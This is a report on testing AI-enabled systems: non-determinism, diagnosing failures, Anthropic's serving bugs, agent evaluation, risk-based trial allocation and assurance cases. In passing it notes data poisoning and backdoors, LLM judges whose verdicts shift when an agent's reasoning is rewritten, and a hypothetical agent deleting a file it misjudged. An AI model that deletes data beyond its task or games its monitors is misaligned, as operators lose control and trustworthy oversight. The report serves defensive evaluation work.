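Testers could arguably avoid all this by fixing every seed, setting the temperature to 0 and going back to ordinary pass-or-fail tests. That is good advice for debugging, because engineers can then replay a failure exactly. Pham and colleagues recommend repeatable training for the same purpose, though this requires repeatable software operations as well as fixed seeds.

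When a test is meant to measure reliability, fixing the seed hides the variation that users will see. If a mission passes on 90% of seeds, it will either always pass or always fail with a given seed, so running it 100 times with that seed gives no more information than running it once. The result may also change after the next model update. Wang calls fixing the seed brittle because it works only for exactly the same model.

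Lowering the temperature for the test has a similar drawback, since it measures a system that nobody will use. One agent in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller adds that lowering the temperature may not make the estimate more precise. The model can start to always get a question right that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it used to get right 40% of the time. The variation between runs then becomes variation between questions, which reruns cannot reduce.

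The proposal is more convincing if the operators also fix the seed in service and use repeatable arithmetic, because the same input will then give the same output for everyone. But people seldom send exactly the same input twice. One operator may type "list the vehicles" and another "list all vehicles", and a model that is sensitive to wording can give them different reports. Testers would still need many varied inputs to estimate how often the system succeeds.

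Exact repeatability is most valuable when someone may need to reproduce a particular output later, for example in an accident investigation. It would probably take little effort to achieve for the invented detector, which runs on one known chip and handles one image at a time. The operators of the report writer, which runs on a shared server, could instead save every report with its full prompt, model version and settings. Testers should run each mission with new seeds at the settings used in service, and record every seed so that engineers can try to reproduce failures.

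## How the sources combine and how to tell them apart

Engineers who can reproduce a failure still have to decide what to repair. When the hypothetical detector misses a van in snow, the cause might be mislabelled pictures, an unlucky training run or a rounding difference on the drone's chip. Correcting the labels would not fix a rounding difference. Engineers therefore need to know whether data quality, opacity and non-determinism are separate problems, and whether they can tell them apart by experiment.

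### Whether the sources are distinct

Poor data quality, opacity and non-determinism can each occur without the others. A risk score with three readable rules gives the same answer every time, but it will be wrong if it learned those rules from bad records. A program that picks patrol routes with a random number generator is non-deterministic, even though it has no training data and any programmer can read it. A neural network with excellent data and repeatable arithmetic is still opaque. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists data quality, unpredictability and lack of explainability as separate challenges.

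The separation is less clean once training starts. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the output of a trained model on a given input as

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ)

Here S is the training data and ξ is the random choices made during training. F is the average output over many training runs, and ε, the non-deterministic part, is how far one particular run departs from that average. The data affect ε as well as F, because retrained copies tend to disagree where there are too few examples to determine the answer. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) look for training examples that drastically change the spread of results between runs without necessarily changing the average. A wide spread can therefore result from too little data, and adding data can reduce it.

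Opacity is a different kind of problem because a detector misses the same vans whether or not anyone can read its parameters. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) says that inscrutability complicates risk measurement, and that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or low. The Department of Defense, however, says the biggest risk factor with many learned models is poor understanding of when they are reliable.

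Both can be right, because risk depends on what people do as well as on how often the model fails. Operators who know that the detector is poor in snow can send someone to look, while operators who don't know will trust it, so the same failure rate leads to more harm. Kapusta and colleagues similarly describe explanations as a way for users to avoid some mishaps. Opacity mainly limits what testers and users know, so it can raise the risk without causing more failures.

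Opacity can also be mistaken for non-determinism. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that opacity can make a system unpredictable for its users. A repeatable detector will seem erratic to an operator who cannot tell which cue it relies on, so complaints about "random" behaviour are weak evidence that outputs vary for the same input.

Lanus and colleagues instead divide the risks by stage, into those from the data, the models, and the use of the system. This helps a manager decide who should act and when. It is less useful for diagnosis, because the fault that caused a missed van could have entered at any stage.

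### Four experiments on a missed van

Suppose again that the detector misses 20 of 50 vans in snow. Engineers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time.

| Experiment | Result | What it rules out | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same image on the same model | The model always misses the van | Frequent variation between runs | Why it misses the van |
| | It sometimes finds the van | A completely fixed error | Which hardware or software varies |
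| Retrain on the same data with new seeds | All copies miss about 20 | An unlucky training run | Whether the data, the model's design or the training objective is to blame |
| | The copies differ widely | Data that settle the answer | Whether more data would settle it |
| Compare matched old and new images | Similar error rates | A large change since the test | Why the weakness was there from the start |
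| | More errors on new images | A weakness that was always this bad | What changed |
| Correct the suspect data and retrain | Fewer misses, seed after seed | Luck as the reason for the improvement | What the new models rely on |
| | No consistent change | Those data as the main cause | Other data, the model's design, image quality |

In the first experiment, if the model misses the van in all 100 replays, the engineers can be 95% confident that it would find the van less than 3% of the time. The replays should use the drone's own chip and software. If the model finds the van in every replay after missing it in flight, the engineers should suspect the camera link, the reporting threshold or something else outside the model before they pay for retraining.

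Retraining with new seeds predicts how a new model would behave on average, not how one specific model would have behaved with different data (*MAGIC*, 2025). Suppose the original model missed 20 vans and ten new copies miss an average of eight. The data and the training method then account for about eight of the original's misses, and the other 12 came from chance in the original run. According to *MAGIC*, that part of the error cannot be attributed to data, though better coverage of snow might have reduced the role of chance. The developer could ship the best of the ten copies, but because of underspecification it may perform worse in conditions nobody has tested.

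The third experiment needs no training, so a team short of time can do it second. The engineers take images of vans in snow from the last accepted test and match them to the recent ones for light, viewing angle and distance. If the model misses 16 of 40 old vans, the miss rate is 40% in both sets and the weakness probably predates the test. In a test of several thousand images, 16 misses would hardly have changed the total score. But with so few images in the comparison, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so a moderate change could go unnoticed. If the model misses only two of the 40, something has changed, and drift detectors may help to find out what. People should label both sets under the current rules, or a new labelling rule will look like a new kind of image.

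The fourth experiment is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the engineers find 300 snow pictures in which labellers overlooked the vans. They correct the labels and retrain once, and the misses fall from 20 to 12. A new seed alone could have caused that drop. Ranking the training images by influence does not avoid the problem, because the rankings also change with the seed. According to *f-INE* (2025), removing influential examples is therefore not guaranteed to change the model in predictable ways.

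A better design trains models in pairs that share a seed, with one model given the old labels and the other the corrected ones. If the correction has no effect, the chance that the corrected model does better in all of ten pairs is one in 1,024. If the developer gives one model in each pair new snow pictures instead of corrected labels, the other should get the same number of new pictures without snow, since extra pictures may help whatever they show.

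*LoRIF* (2026) used such a design to measure the effect of removing single examples. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one language model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, 2,550 runs in total. The models for each seed started from the same parameters and saw the examples in the same order. Removing an example shrank its batch from eight to seven, so every later batch stayed the same. This was practical because the training set had only 1,024 short texts. Training ten pairs of large vision models would take considerable compute, which is a reason to try the less demanding experiments first.

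None of the four experiments can identify opacity as the source of the failure. Engineers need the experiments because the models are opaque, and the models remain opaque after a successful repair. The new models find the vans, but engineers need explanation tools and further trials to learn what the models rely on.

### Three faults at once

The sequence works best when a failure has one main cause. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. The company eventually found three overlapping faults, which it described that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. All three were in the software and servers that run the models, not in the training data or the models themselves.

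The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests for the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced work between servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users got a string of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

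The second came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and some computer code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault had a longer history. Claude calculated the probabilities of possible next tokens with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, different steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable, and the token that was actually most probable dropped out of consideration. Anthropic had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been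 hiding another bug. A fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the error appeared also depended on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. These missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer still passes. The evaluations were also noisy. Anthropic does not say how much worse the affected answers were, but if a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a good answer, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average by 0.16 points. A test of 1,000 questions with a 90% pass rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so it could not detect that drop.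 If 16% of requests were misrouted, the average would fall by 3.2 points, which the test might detect, but only if its questions passed through the same routing as users' requests.

The pattern in the complaints was also hard to see, because the first reports looked like normal variation in user feedback. Later, each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and together the symptoms looked like random decline. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where something had gone wrong.

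Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, and specific examples from users helped it separate the faults. For the compiler bug, engineers wrote a short program that gave wrong results on a TPU and correct ones on an ordinary processor, which placed the fault in the chip's software. They reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, then noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same bug. Anthropic added Opus 3 to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, ten minutes before announcing that it knew the root causes. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

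A tester who started with the missed-van experiments could easily have misdiagnosed the compiler bug and sticky routing. With the compiler bug, the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, which looks like ordinary random sampling. With sticky routing, repeated questions in one conversation keep getting poor answers, which looks like a fixed weakness in the model. Before retraining anything, testers should therefore run the saved inputs through a reference copy that uses the same model file on different hardware with the simplest software available. This would take an afternoon for the invented detector.

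### Agents that remember, choose and act

The experiments rely on testers being able to change one thing while keeping the rest of the system fixed. This is much harder with an agent that keeps a memory and decides its own next step. For example, the hypothetical drone's operators might add an agent that reads the detector's reports, checks the weather, recalls earlier missions and proposes where to fly next.

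In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) extracted 240 established testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO organisations, and identified what each one assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and argue that AI agents weaken all of them.

| Group | What testing assumes | What agents do |
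|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample them | Work out new actions as they go |
| | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Choose which sources to consult |
| | The connected tools and systems are fixed | Gain tools or helper agents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Let each step, and past memories, shape the next step |
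| | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Change as their memory grows |
| | The objective stays the same | Reorder priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict the whole | Pass each other free text that no specification covers |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Act quickly and hand work to other agents |

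Testing now has to cover a trajectory, the whole sequence of steps, tool calls and memories that leads to a result, rather than a single output. The hypothetical agent might propose the right search area after deleting an old mission file it misidentified as a duplicate. A test of the proposal alone would pass it. Grouping actions by type can be just as misleading. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, a system proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance team between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force advances. A tester who samples one reassignment and treats it as typical could miss the dangerous one.

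The assumption about evidence is the hardest to uphold with existing methods. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships and passes it from one watch to the next without marking which parts are observations and which are its own inferences. What it passes on shapes what it does next. Nobody has installed new software, so nothing prompts a new test, and the records still show the approved configuration. Comparing the model file's digital fingerprint with the tested version would not reveal the change, because the memory is stored outside that file.

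Some faults exist only between components. In another scenario, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound by itself, but the plans assume different timetables, and the conflict appears only when a coordinating agent combines them. *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) proposes testing a language model that looks up documents at four levels: the model, its components, the combined capability, and the system with its users. If the answers are poor, the component tests can show whether the search found the wrong documents or the model misused the right ones, but they cannot reveal a conflict between two parts that both pass.

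Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, gives a real example. On 26 March, the company changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. It should have done this once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug was in the interaction between the agent's memory management, the programming interface and the model's reasoning feature. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed it. Two unrelated experiments also hid it inside the company, and engineers took over a week to find the cause.

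### Twenty steps at 99%

Suppose the invented agent takes 20 steps to plan a flight and gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance that the whole plan is right is

0.99²⁰ = 0.818, or 82%.

With 100 steps it would be 37%.

Errors are often not independent, because the output of one step is the input to the next. If the agent misreads the map at step 2, several later steps may go wrong for the same reason. This clustering can make 82% too pessimistic. If all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, 99% of the plans are free of errors. At the other extreme, if no run has more than one error, 20% of the plans contain one. A tester who knows only that every step is right 99% of the time can therefore say only that between 80% and 99% of plans are free of errors.

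The 99% figure may be wrong. Testers who check a step separately usually give it clean inputs, but in service the step gets whatever the previous one produced. If each step is right only 97% of the time under those conditions, multiplying gives a 54% chance that every step is right.

The other condition fails whenever the agent notices its own mistakes. If it repairs half of them before they matter, the calculation becomes 0.995²⁰, or 90%. Recovery helps users, but it can hide a fault from any test that scores only the final result, as Anthropic found in 2025. Some steps, such as sending an order to another unit, cannot be undone.

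Testing complete runs avoids most of these difficulties. If the success rates of individual steps multiply, each step in a 20-step plan must be right 99.95% of the time for 99% of plans to succeed. Showing that with 95% confidence would take 5,962 step trials without a failure, even if all the steps were alike. The usual 299 complete runs take about the same amount of work, since they contain 5,980 steps. If all 299 succeed, they directly support a 99% success rate for whole plans, however errors combine within a run.

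The runs must still be independent. An agent that remembers run 1 may repeat its mistake in run 2. Testers can restore the same memory before every run, but the result then applies only to that memory. To test the agent as operators will use it, testers need to start runs from many different memories, including some built up over months of use.

### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how such systems behave as a whole. They propose ten narrower claims for the first three groups of assumptions and leave supervisability for later work, because it depends on studies of human operators. They consider four kinds of claim recoverable if the methods mature:

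- the agent works acceptably in a limited role under stated conditions;
- testers can recognise a bad trajectory even when the final answer looks fine;
- software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect;
- variation between runs stays within a measured range.

The third looks the most secure because the check can be conventional software that testers examine separately from the agent. A program that rejects any flight through closed airspace works the same way whatever the agent remembers. But the check protects only against dangers that someone has written down.

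The second is much weaker. People cannot read all the trajectories, so developers often use another language model to judge them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting an agent's reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to explore and sort cases, but not to certify a system.

When an agent's behaviour does change, engineers can adapt the first missed-van experiment. They record every answer the agent receives from its tools and from the model, then play those answers back to reproduce the run. To test the effect of memory, they alter the stored items while keeping the tools and surroundings the same, and compare the results with those of an agent that has no memory. This works best if the software labels each memory with its source when it creates it, but developers rarely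 build this in. Engineers can test instructions in the same way. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from Claude Code's standing instructions to measure the effect of each, and one of their evaluations showed that a request for shorter answers had lowered performance by 3%, which several weeks of earlier testing had not revealed.

The review is limited because Richard and colleagues inferred the strain on each assumption from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing any system. Classified programmes may also have already solved some of the problems. Many of the remedies the review discusses come from recent preprints, and nobody has tried them in military command. But the argument about memory needs little experimental support, because a system that stores new information and acts on it is no longer quite the system that the testers examined.

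They propose giving evidence an expiry date and a named owner. For the hypothetical flight planner, the approval might cover search proposals over the four agreed terrains and lapse after 60 days, after 100 missions' worth of new memories, or when anyone connects a new tool. Nobody yet knows how to set such numbers well, and Richard and colleagues list how much change should trigger a new test as a main unresolved question.

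## Allocating tests by risk

Showing 99% reliability separately in each of the invented detector's 144 combinations would take more than 43,000 failure-free trials, so a team that can run only 600 has to decide where to use them. In risk-informed testing, the team concentrates trials where a mistaken belief about the system would do the most harm. Allocating trials in proportion to use would give a condition that makes up 5% of flights only 30 trials, even if a failure in that condition might kill someone.

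### From harmful outcomes to tests

Testers start by naming the outcomes they want to prevent. Suppose ground crews drive along roads that the hypothetical drone has reported clear. The main danger is a collision with a vehicle that the detector missed, and low recall matters only because the crews act on the drone's reports.

The next step is to link each outcome to a possible source, because the useful test depends on the source.

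| Harmful outcome | Possible source | Informative test |
|---|---|---|
| A crew meets a vehicle that the detector missed in snow | Too few snow pictures in training | Passes over vehicles in snow |
| A crew meets a truck half hidden by trees | A labelling rule that left out hidden vehicles | Comparison of the labels with operators' own judgements |
| Misses increase a year after approval | More night flying than during the tests | Labelled samples from recent flights |
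| The written mission report omits a vehicle | Variation between runs of the language model | Repeated runs of the same mission |

Testers then estimate how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. They rarely know the likelihood, so a range reflects their knowledge more accurately than a single figure. For example, they might estimate that the detector fails on 0 to 50% of passes over snow. Relative scores are often enough for consequences, but the people accountable for the harm should set them.

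The team can choose between tests by asking which result would change a decision. If operators would stop flying over snow at a failure rate above 20%, and the estimated range is 0 to 50%, snow trials could settle whether to fly. If the range for desert at noon is 0 to 5%, and operators would fly there at any rate within it, more desert trials have little value.

Finally, someone with authority decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing reduces the danger from missed vehicles only when people use the results to repair the detector, restrict its use or warn its operators. Kapusta and colleagues count poor understanding of a risk as part of what the decision-maker accepts, and let each programme set its own limit.

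### Older ways of ranking risks

Software teams have long practised risk-based testing, in which they score each feature for how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure would do, multiply the two scores, and test the features with the highest results first. Complicated code, recent changes and past defects suggest that failure is more likely. These signs are less helpful for a learned model, for which gaps in the training data are usually a better guide.

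System-safety engineers use similar reasoning to decide how thorough their work must be. Kapusta and colleagues take their basic terms from MIL-STD-882E, the US defence standard for system safety. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, a mishap is an event that causes harm, and risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. A detector that misses vans in snow is a hazard, and a resulting collision is a mishap.

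For software, MIL-STD-882E has engineers combine the severity of a possible mishap with the software's degree of control, rather than rely on probability alone, because they seldom have the historical data to estimate probability. The result determines the level of rigour, meaning the analyses and tests the team must carry out. At the highest level, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At a low level, safety testing may be enough. With the same model, the invented detector would therefore need less rigour if an operator checks the road before sending a crew than if its report automatically dispatches a driverless truck.

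Car makers have a comparable scheme in ISO 26262, which rates hazardous events by severity, exposure and how well the driver can control them. Teams can use the resulting levels to decide how much work to do, but not to predict how reliable the system will be. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, were astonished that users of another graded standard, IEC 61508, still disagreed about what reliability its recommended practices justify. For learned components, a high level of rigour should also require reviews of the data and labels.

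### The TRAITES framework

Lanus and colleagues presented their Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy, or TRAITES, in September 2025. Its main question is how to test AI-enabled systems so as to "buy down" risk, and four others follow from it:

- What is risk?
- What can testing tell us?
- When shouldn't we use testing?
- What must we know about the system before we test it?

They start from the view that engineers already know how to test complex systems, that AI is different because of its data and uses, and that AI testing is currently used to fix engineering problems rather than to validate systems before deployment.

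Lanus and colleagues leave open the question of when not to test, but some answers follow from the steps above. A test is a poor choice if no result would change a decision, if checking the data would answer the question with less effort, or if the failure is too rare to appear in any practical number of trials. Forbidding a dangerous use may also be better than measuring how dangerous it is.

TRAITES has four levels of testing, which its authors call a hierarchy of dependencies.

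| Level | What it covers | Example for the invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy system and application domain | Ordinary hardware and software tests, and environmental data that serve as a test oracle | Camera checks; surveyed positions of the test vehicles |
| Learning components | Opaque parts that learn from data | Detection of each vehicle type in each terrain |
| System integration | Interaction with other subsystems and with people | Whether operators notice and understand a report |
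| Test schedules | Rapid retraining, learning in service and changes in the environment | New tests after retraining or a rise in night flying |

The order matters because results at one level depend on the levels before it. If the surveyed positions of the test vehicles are wrong, every detection score based on them is wrong too. Lanus and colleagues advise testers to focus on what the new technology has changed while still following established practice for the rest of the system.

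Testers tailor the plan to four factors. The first is the lifecycle phase, since an attacker might poison the data during collection, trigger a backdoor after deployment or tamper with a later update. The others are the problem domain (such as vehicle detection, radio signals or misinformation), the learning algorithm (such as an image network, reinforcement learning or a language model), and whether the AI interacts with people, other hardware and software, or its environment. Testers use these factors to list the risks, then choose methods and metrics that reduce them. For the invented detector, the plan would emphasise gaps in the image data, and the language model that writes its mission reports would need repeated runs.

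The main example is cognitive electronic warfare, which uses AI to help recognise radio and radar signals and decide how to jam them or resist jamming. Researchers use deep learning to filter and identify signals, computer vision to recognise radar waveforms, and reinforcement learning to choose when and how to jam. Lanus and colleagues give four reasons why such systems are hard to test: their interactions with the environment involve chance, they learn in service, they work in teams with people, and the whole system is complex. Tailored testing would treat a signal classifier that stays fixed during a mission differently from a jammer that learns during it. The classifier mainly needs tests that cover the signals well, while the jammer also needs almost continuous testing.

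The public source for TRAITES is a set of workshop slides, which do not include a test plan for the electronic-warfare example or a rule for dividing a budget. The framework is a sensible checklist, but there appears to be no published trial showing that teams who use it find more serious failures or make better decisions.

Other work aims to make planning more repeatable. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (2025) describes checklists whose answers lead to recommendations for the test plan. If engineers have defined the hardware's limits, for example, the plan should include tests up to those limits. The Systems Engineering Research Center's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025) addresses test planning for resilience and cyber survivability.

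### Dividing 600 trials

Suppose the testers of the example detector have 600 trials and divide its uses into three groups. They are least sure about snow and towns at night, because the training data contain neither. They give a miss in a town at night the highest consequence score because people are likely to be on the road.

One simple rule is to weight each group by the product of its share of use, its consequence score, and the width of the plausible range for its failure rate.

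| Condition | Share of use | Consequence | Width (points) | Weight | Trials by weight | Trials by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town at night | 5% | 10 | 30 | 15.0 | 217 | 30 |
| Snow | 15% | 3 | 50 | 22.5 | 325 | 90 |
| All else | 80% | 1 | 5 | 4.0 | 58 | 480 |
| Total | 100% | | | 41.5 | 600 | 600 |

Town at night, for example, gets 15/41.5 of the 600 trials, or 217. The rule is illustrative and has no theoretical derivation. Changing the consequence score for town at night from 10 to 5 would cut its trials from 217 to 132, so teams should try several plausible scores before booking flights.

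The allocation also distorts the overall result unless testers correct for it. Suppose the detector fails on 26 of the 217 passes over towns at night, 65 of the 325 over snow and one of the other 58. That makes 92 failures in 600 trials, or 15.3%, but most of the trials took place in conditions that operators rarely meet. The correction weights each group's failure rate by its share of use:

overall failure rate = Σ share × (failures / trials)

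The weighted average is (0.05 × 12.0%) + (0.15 × 20.0%) + (0.80 × 1.7%), or about 5.0%. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) describes the general principle that testers can sample some inputs more heavily than others and still get an unbiased estimate if they adjust for the uneven sampling.

Multiplying each term by its consequence score gives the expected harm. If a failure in ordinary conditions counts as one unit of harm, 100 passes cause about 6.0 units in towns at night, 9.0 in snow and 1.4 elsewhere, a total of 16.4.

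### What the allocation gives up

Concentrating trials on dangerous conditions makes the estimate of harm more precise, but it can make the estimate of overall reliability less precise. The standard error of the overall failure rate is

√[Σ share² × p(1 − p) / n],

where p is the failure rate in a group and n is its number of trials. For the expected harm, each share is first multiplied by its consequence score.

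Neyman allocation, the standard statistical method for dividing trials among groups, gives each group trials in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. For pass-or-fail trials, that standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)], where p is the group's failure rate. Including the consequence scores makes the allocation account for harm. The table compares four ways of dividing the trials, using the failure rates above.

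| Allocation | Town at night | Snow | All else | Standard error of failure rate (points) | Standard error of harm (units per 100 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By use | 30 | 90 | 480 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Illustrative rule | 217 | 325 | 58 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Neyman, for the failure rate | 54 | 200 | 346 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Neyman, for harm | 218 | 242 | 140 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The illustrative rule nearly halves the uncertainty about harm compared with testing by use, but it gives the least precise estimate of the failure rate of the four. It probably gives too few trials to ordinary conditions. Even if all 58 trials there succeeded, the failure rate in those conditions could be as high as 5% at 95% confidence, which is no improvement on the testers' initial range. A minimum number of trials for each group would prevent this.

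The benefit of Neyman allocation varies in practice. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) grouped test images by how likely a model was to classify them correctly. Compared with random sampling, this saved no labels on one dataset, but cut the number needed about fivefold on another and tenfold on a third. Sampling each group in proportion to its size was consistently reliable, and Neyman allocation sometimes improved on it. Grouping images by the model's own confidence is riskier. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) found that this method performed drastically worse when the model was a poor fit for the operational data, which is when testers most need it. Grouping by terrain and light avoids this weakness.

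Neyman allocation also requires failure rates that testers learn only from the trials. They could run a few pilot trials and trust the results, but five successes in five trials give an estimated spread of zero, and a naive rule would then never test that condition again. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, avoid this by choosing one trial at a time. For each group, their software draws a random spread, σ, from the values that are plausible given the results so far. It then calculates

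(group size)² × σ² / [n(n + 1)],

which is proportional to how much one more trial would reduce the variance of the overall estimate, and picks the group with the highest figure. A group with few trials has a wide range of plausible spreads, so the software keeps returning to it. In a test on labelled online comments, the method stayed within about 8% of the ideal allocation's efficiency, whereas rules that trusted small pilots could be more than ten times worse. If trials differ in cost, each group's number is divided by the square root of its cost per trial. Snow trials that cost four times as much would thus get half as many trials relative to the other groups.

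Existing test results can help set the initial ranges. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, broke down a detector's results on a large collection of road scenes. The detector found 65% of the 24,650 people in the images, but only five of the 22 who appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues recommend more testing in those conditions or a restriction on use. If the 22 cases are independent, the true detection rate there is very probably below 50%, so a restriction is already justified. The images from foggy nights contained only one truck, which the detector missed, so its detection rate for trucks in those conditions could be almost anywhere from 0 to 100%.

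### Joining the results in an assurance case

Trial results support a decision only together with other evidence, such as who checked the labels and what happens when the detector fails. An assurance case sets out this reasoning as a structured argument from evidence to a claim. For Kapusta and colleagues, the top claim is that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Developers divide it into smaller claims that they can support separately. Part of the case for the invented detector might look like this:

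| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators know how often the detector fails in towns at night | 217 trials, with independent labels | Test vehicles unlike those in service |
| The drone never reports a road clear over snow | A rule in conventional software, with a proof and flight tests | An out-of-date terrain map |
| The team will notice if the pattern of use changes | Flight logs and monthly labelled samples | Nobody has the job of reading them |

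Kapusta and colleagues divide the process into three phases. Developers first agree on the claims and the evidence they will need. They then test and improve the system until the responsible people accept the case. After fielding, they maintain the case by monitoring the system and reassessing it at intervals and after major changes. Agreeing on the evidence in advance makes it harder to choose a convenient claim once the results are in.

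This approach is useful mainly because it can expose gaps between separate reviews. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, security testers look for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical reliability. Both approve the robot, but neither has checked whether someone could make it move dangerously by altering what its camera sees. An assurance case would also need evidence about this attack. An assurance case can still mislead if the people writing it look only for evidence in its favour, so the last column of the table needs as much work as the others.

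Some of the evidence can come from formal verification, which is mathematical proof that software has a stated property. The Department of Defense recommends formal methods to augment testing. Engineers might prove that no small change in brightness can alter a learned detector's answer for a particular image, but they can't prove that it finds vans, because vans have no precise definition. The snow rule is better suited to formal verification because it is short, conventional code.

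*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) identifies two weaknesses of proofs. A proof may contain an error, though proof-checking software has since made this much less likely. A proof also applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real world. For example, a correct proof of the snow rule would not help if the drone's map labelled a snow-covered field as desert.

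Simulation can supply far more trials than a flight programme. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the simulator and the oracle could be trusted. Some real trials are therefore still necessary. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) addresses how to combine tests of different fidelity.

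A formula from survey statistics called the difference estimator, which Fogliato and colleagues applied to image classifiers, suggests one way to do it:

estimate = simulated failure rate + average (real result − simulated result) in matched trials

Suppose a simulator predicts failures on 8% of 10,000 passes. The testers then fly 100 of those passes for real and count 11 failures, where the simulator had predicted eight. The estimated real failure rate is 8% plus the three-point difference, or 11%. If simulation and reality disagreed on only five of the 100 flights, this estimate is about as precise as one from 200 real flights without a simulator. If they disagreed often, the calculation would show that the simulator added little.

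Runtime limits reduce the harm from failures that testing missed. A separate monitor checks the model's output while the system is running and can switch to a safe fallback, such as asking an operator to look at the road. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) proposes using combinatorial tests to find where a model is reliable and recognise when it is leaving that region.

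The monitor needs testing as well. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers a safeguard that disconnects an aircraft's learned perception during taxiing. In one numerical example, at least eight successful disconnections over ten taxi operations would validate the safeguard's performance. That standard is lenient, because a safeguard that worked only 60% of the time would have about a 17% chance of meeting it if the operations were independent. A more useful lesson from the paper is that when operators relax a limit in service, the safety record should keep counting violations of the original limit. Otherwise the record will not show that the safety margin has shrunk.

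### Failures too rare to count

The main objection to allocating tests by risk is that nobody can estimate the likelihood of the worst failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA) calculates how long it would take to test a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit fails about once in ten billion hours, so a single copy would have to run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

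Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could extrapolate from the improvement they see as they remove faults. They fitted a trend to data from experimental programs. For one program, it implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faster testing helps only in special cases. If a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough for a system that receives one input a month, but a flight-control system that handles ten inputs a second gains nothing.

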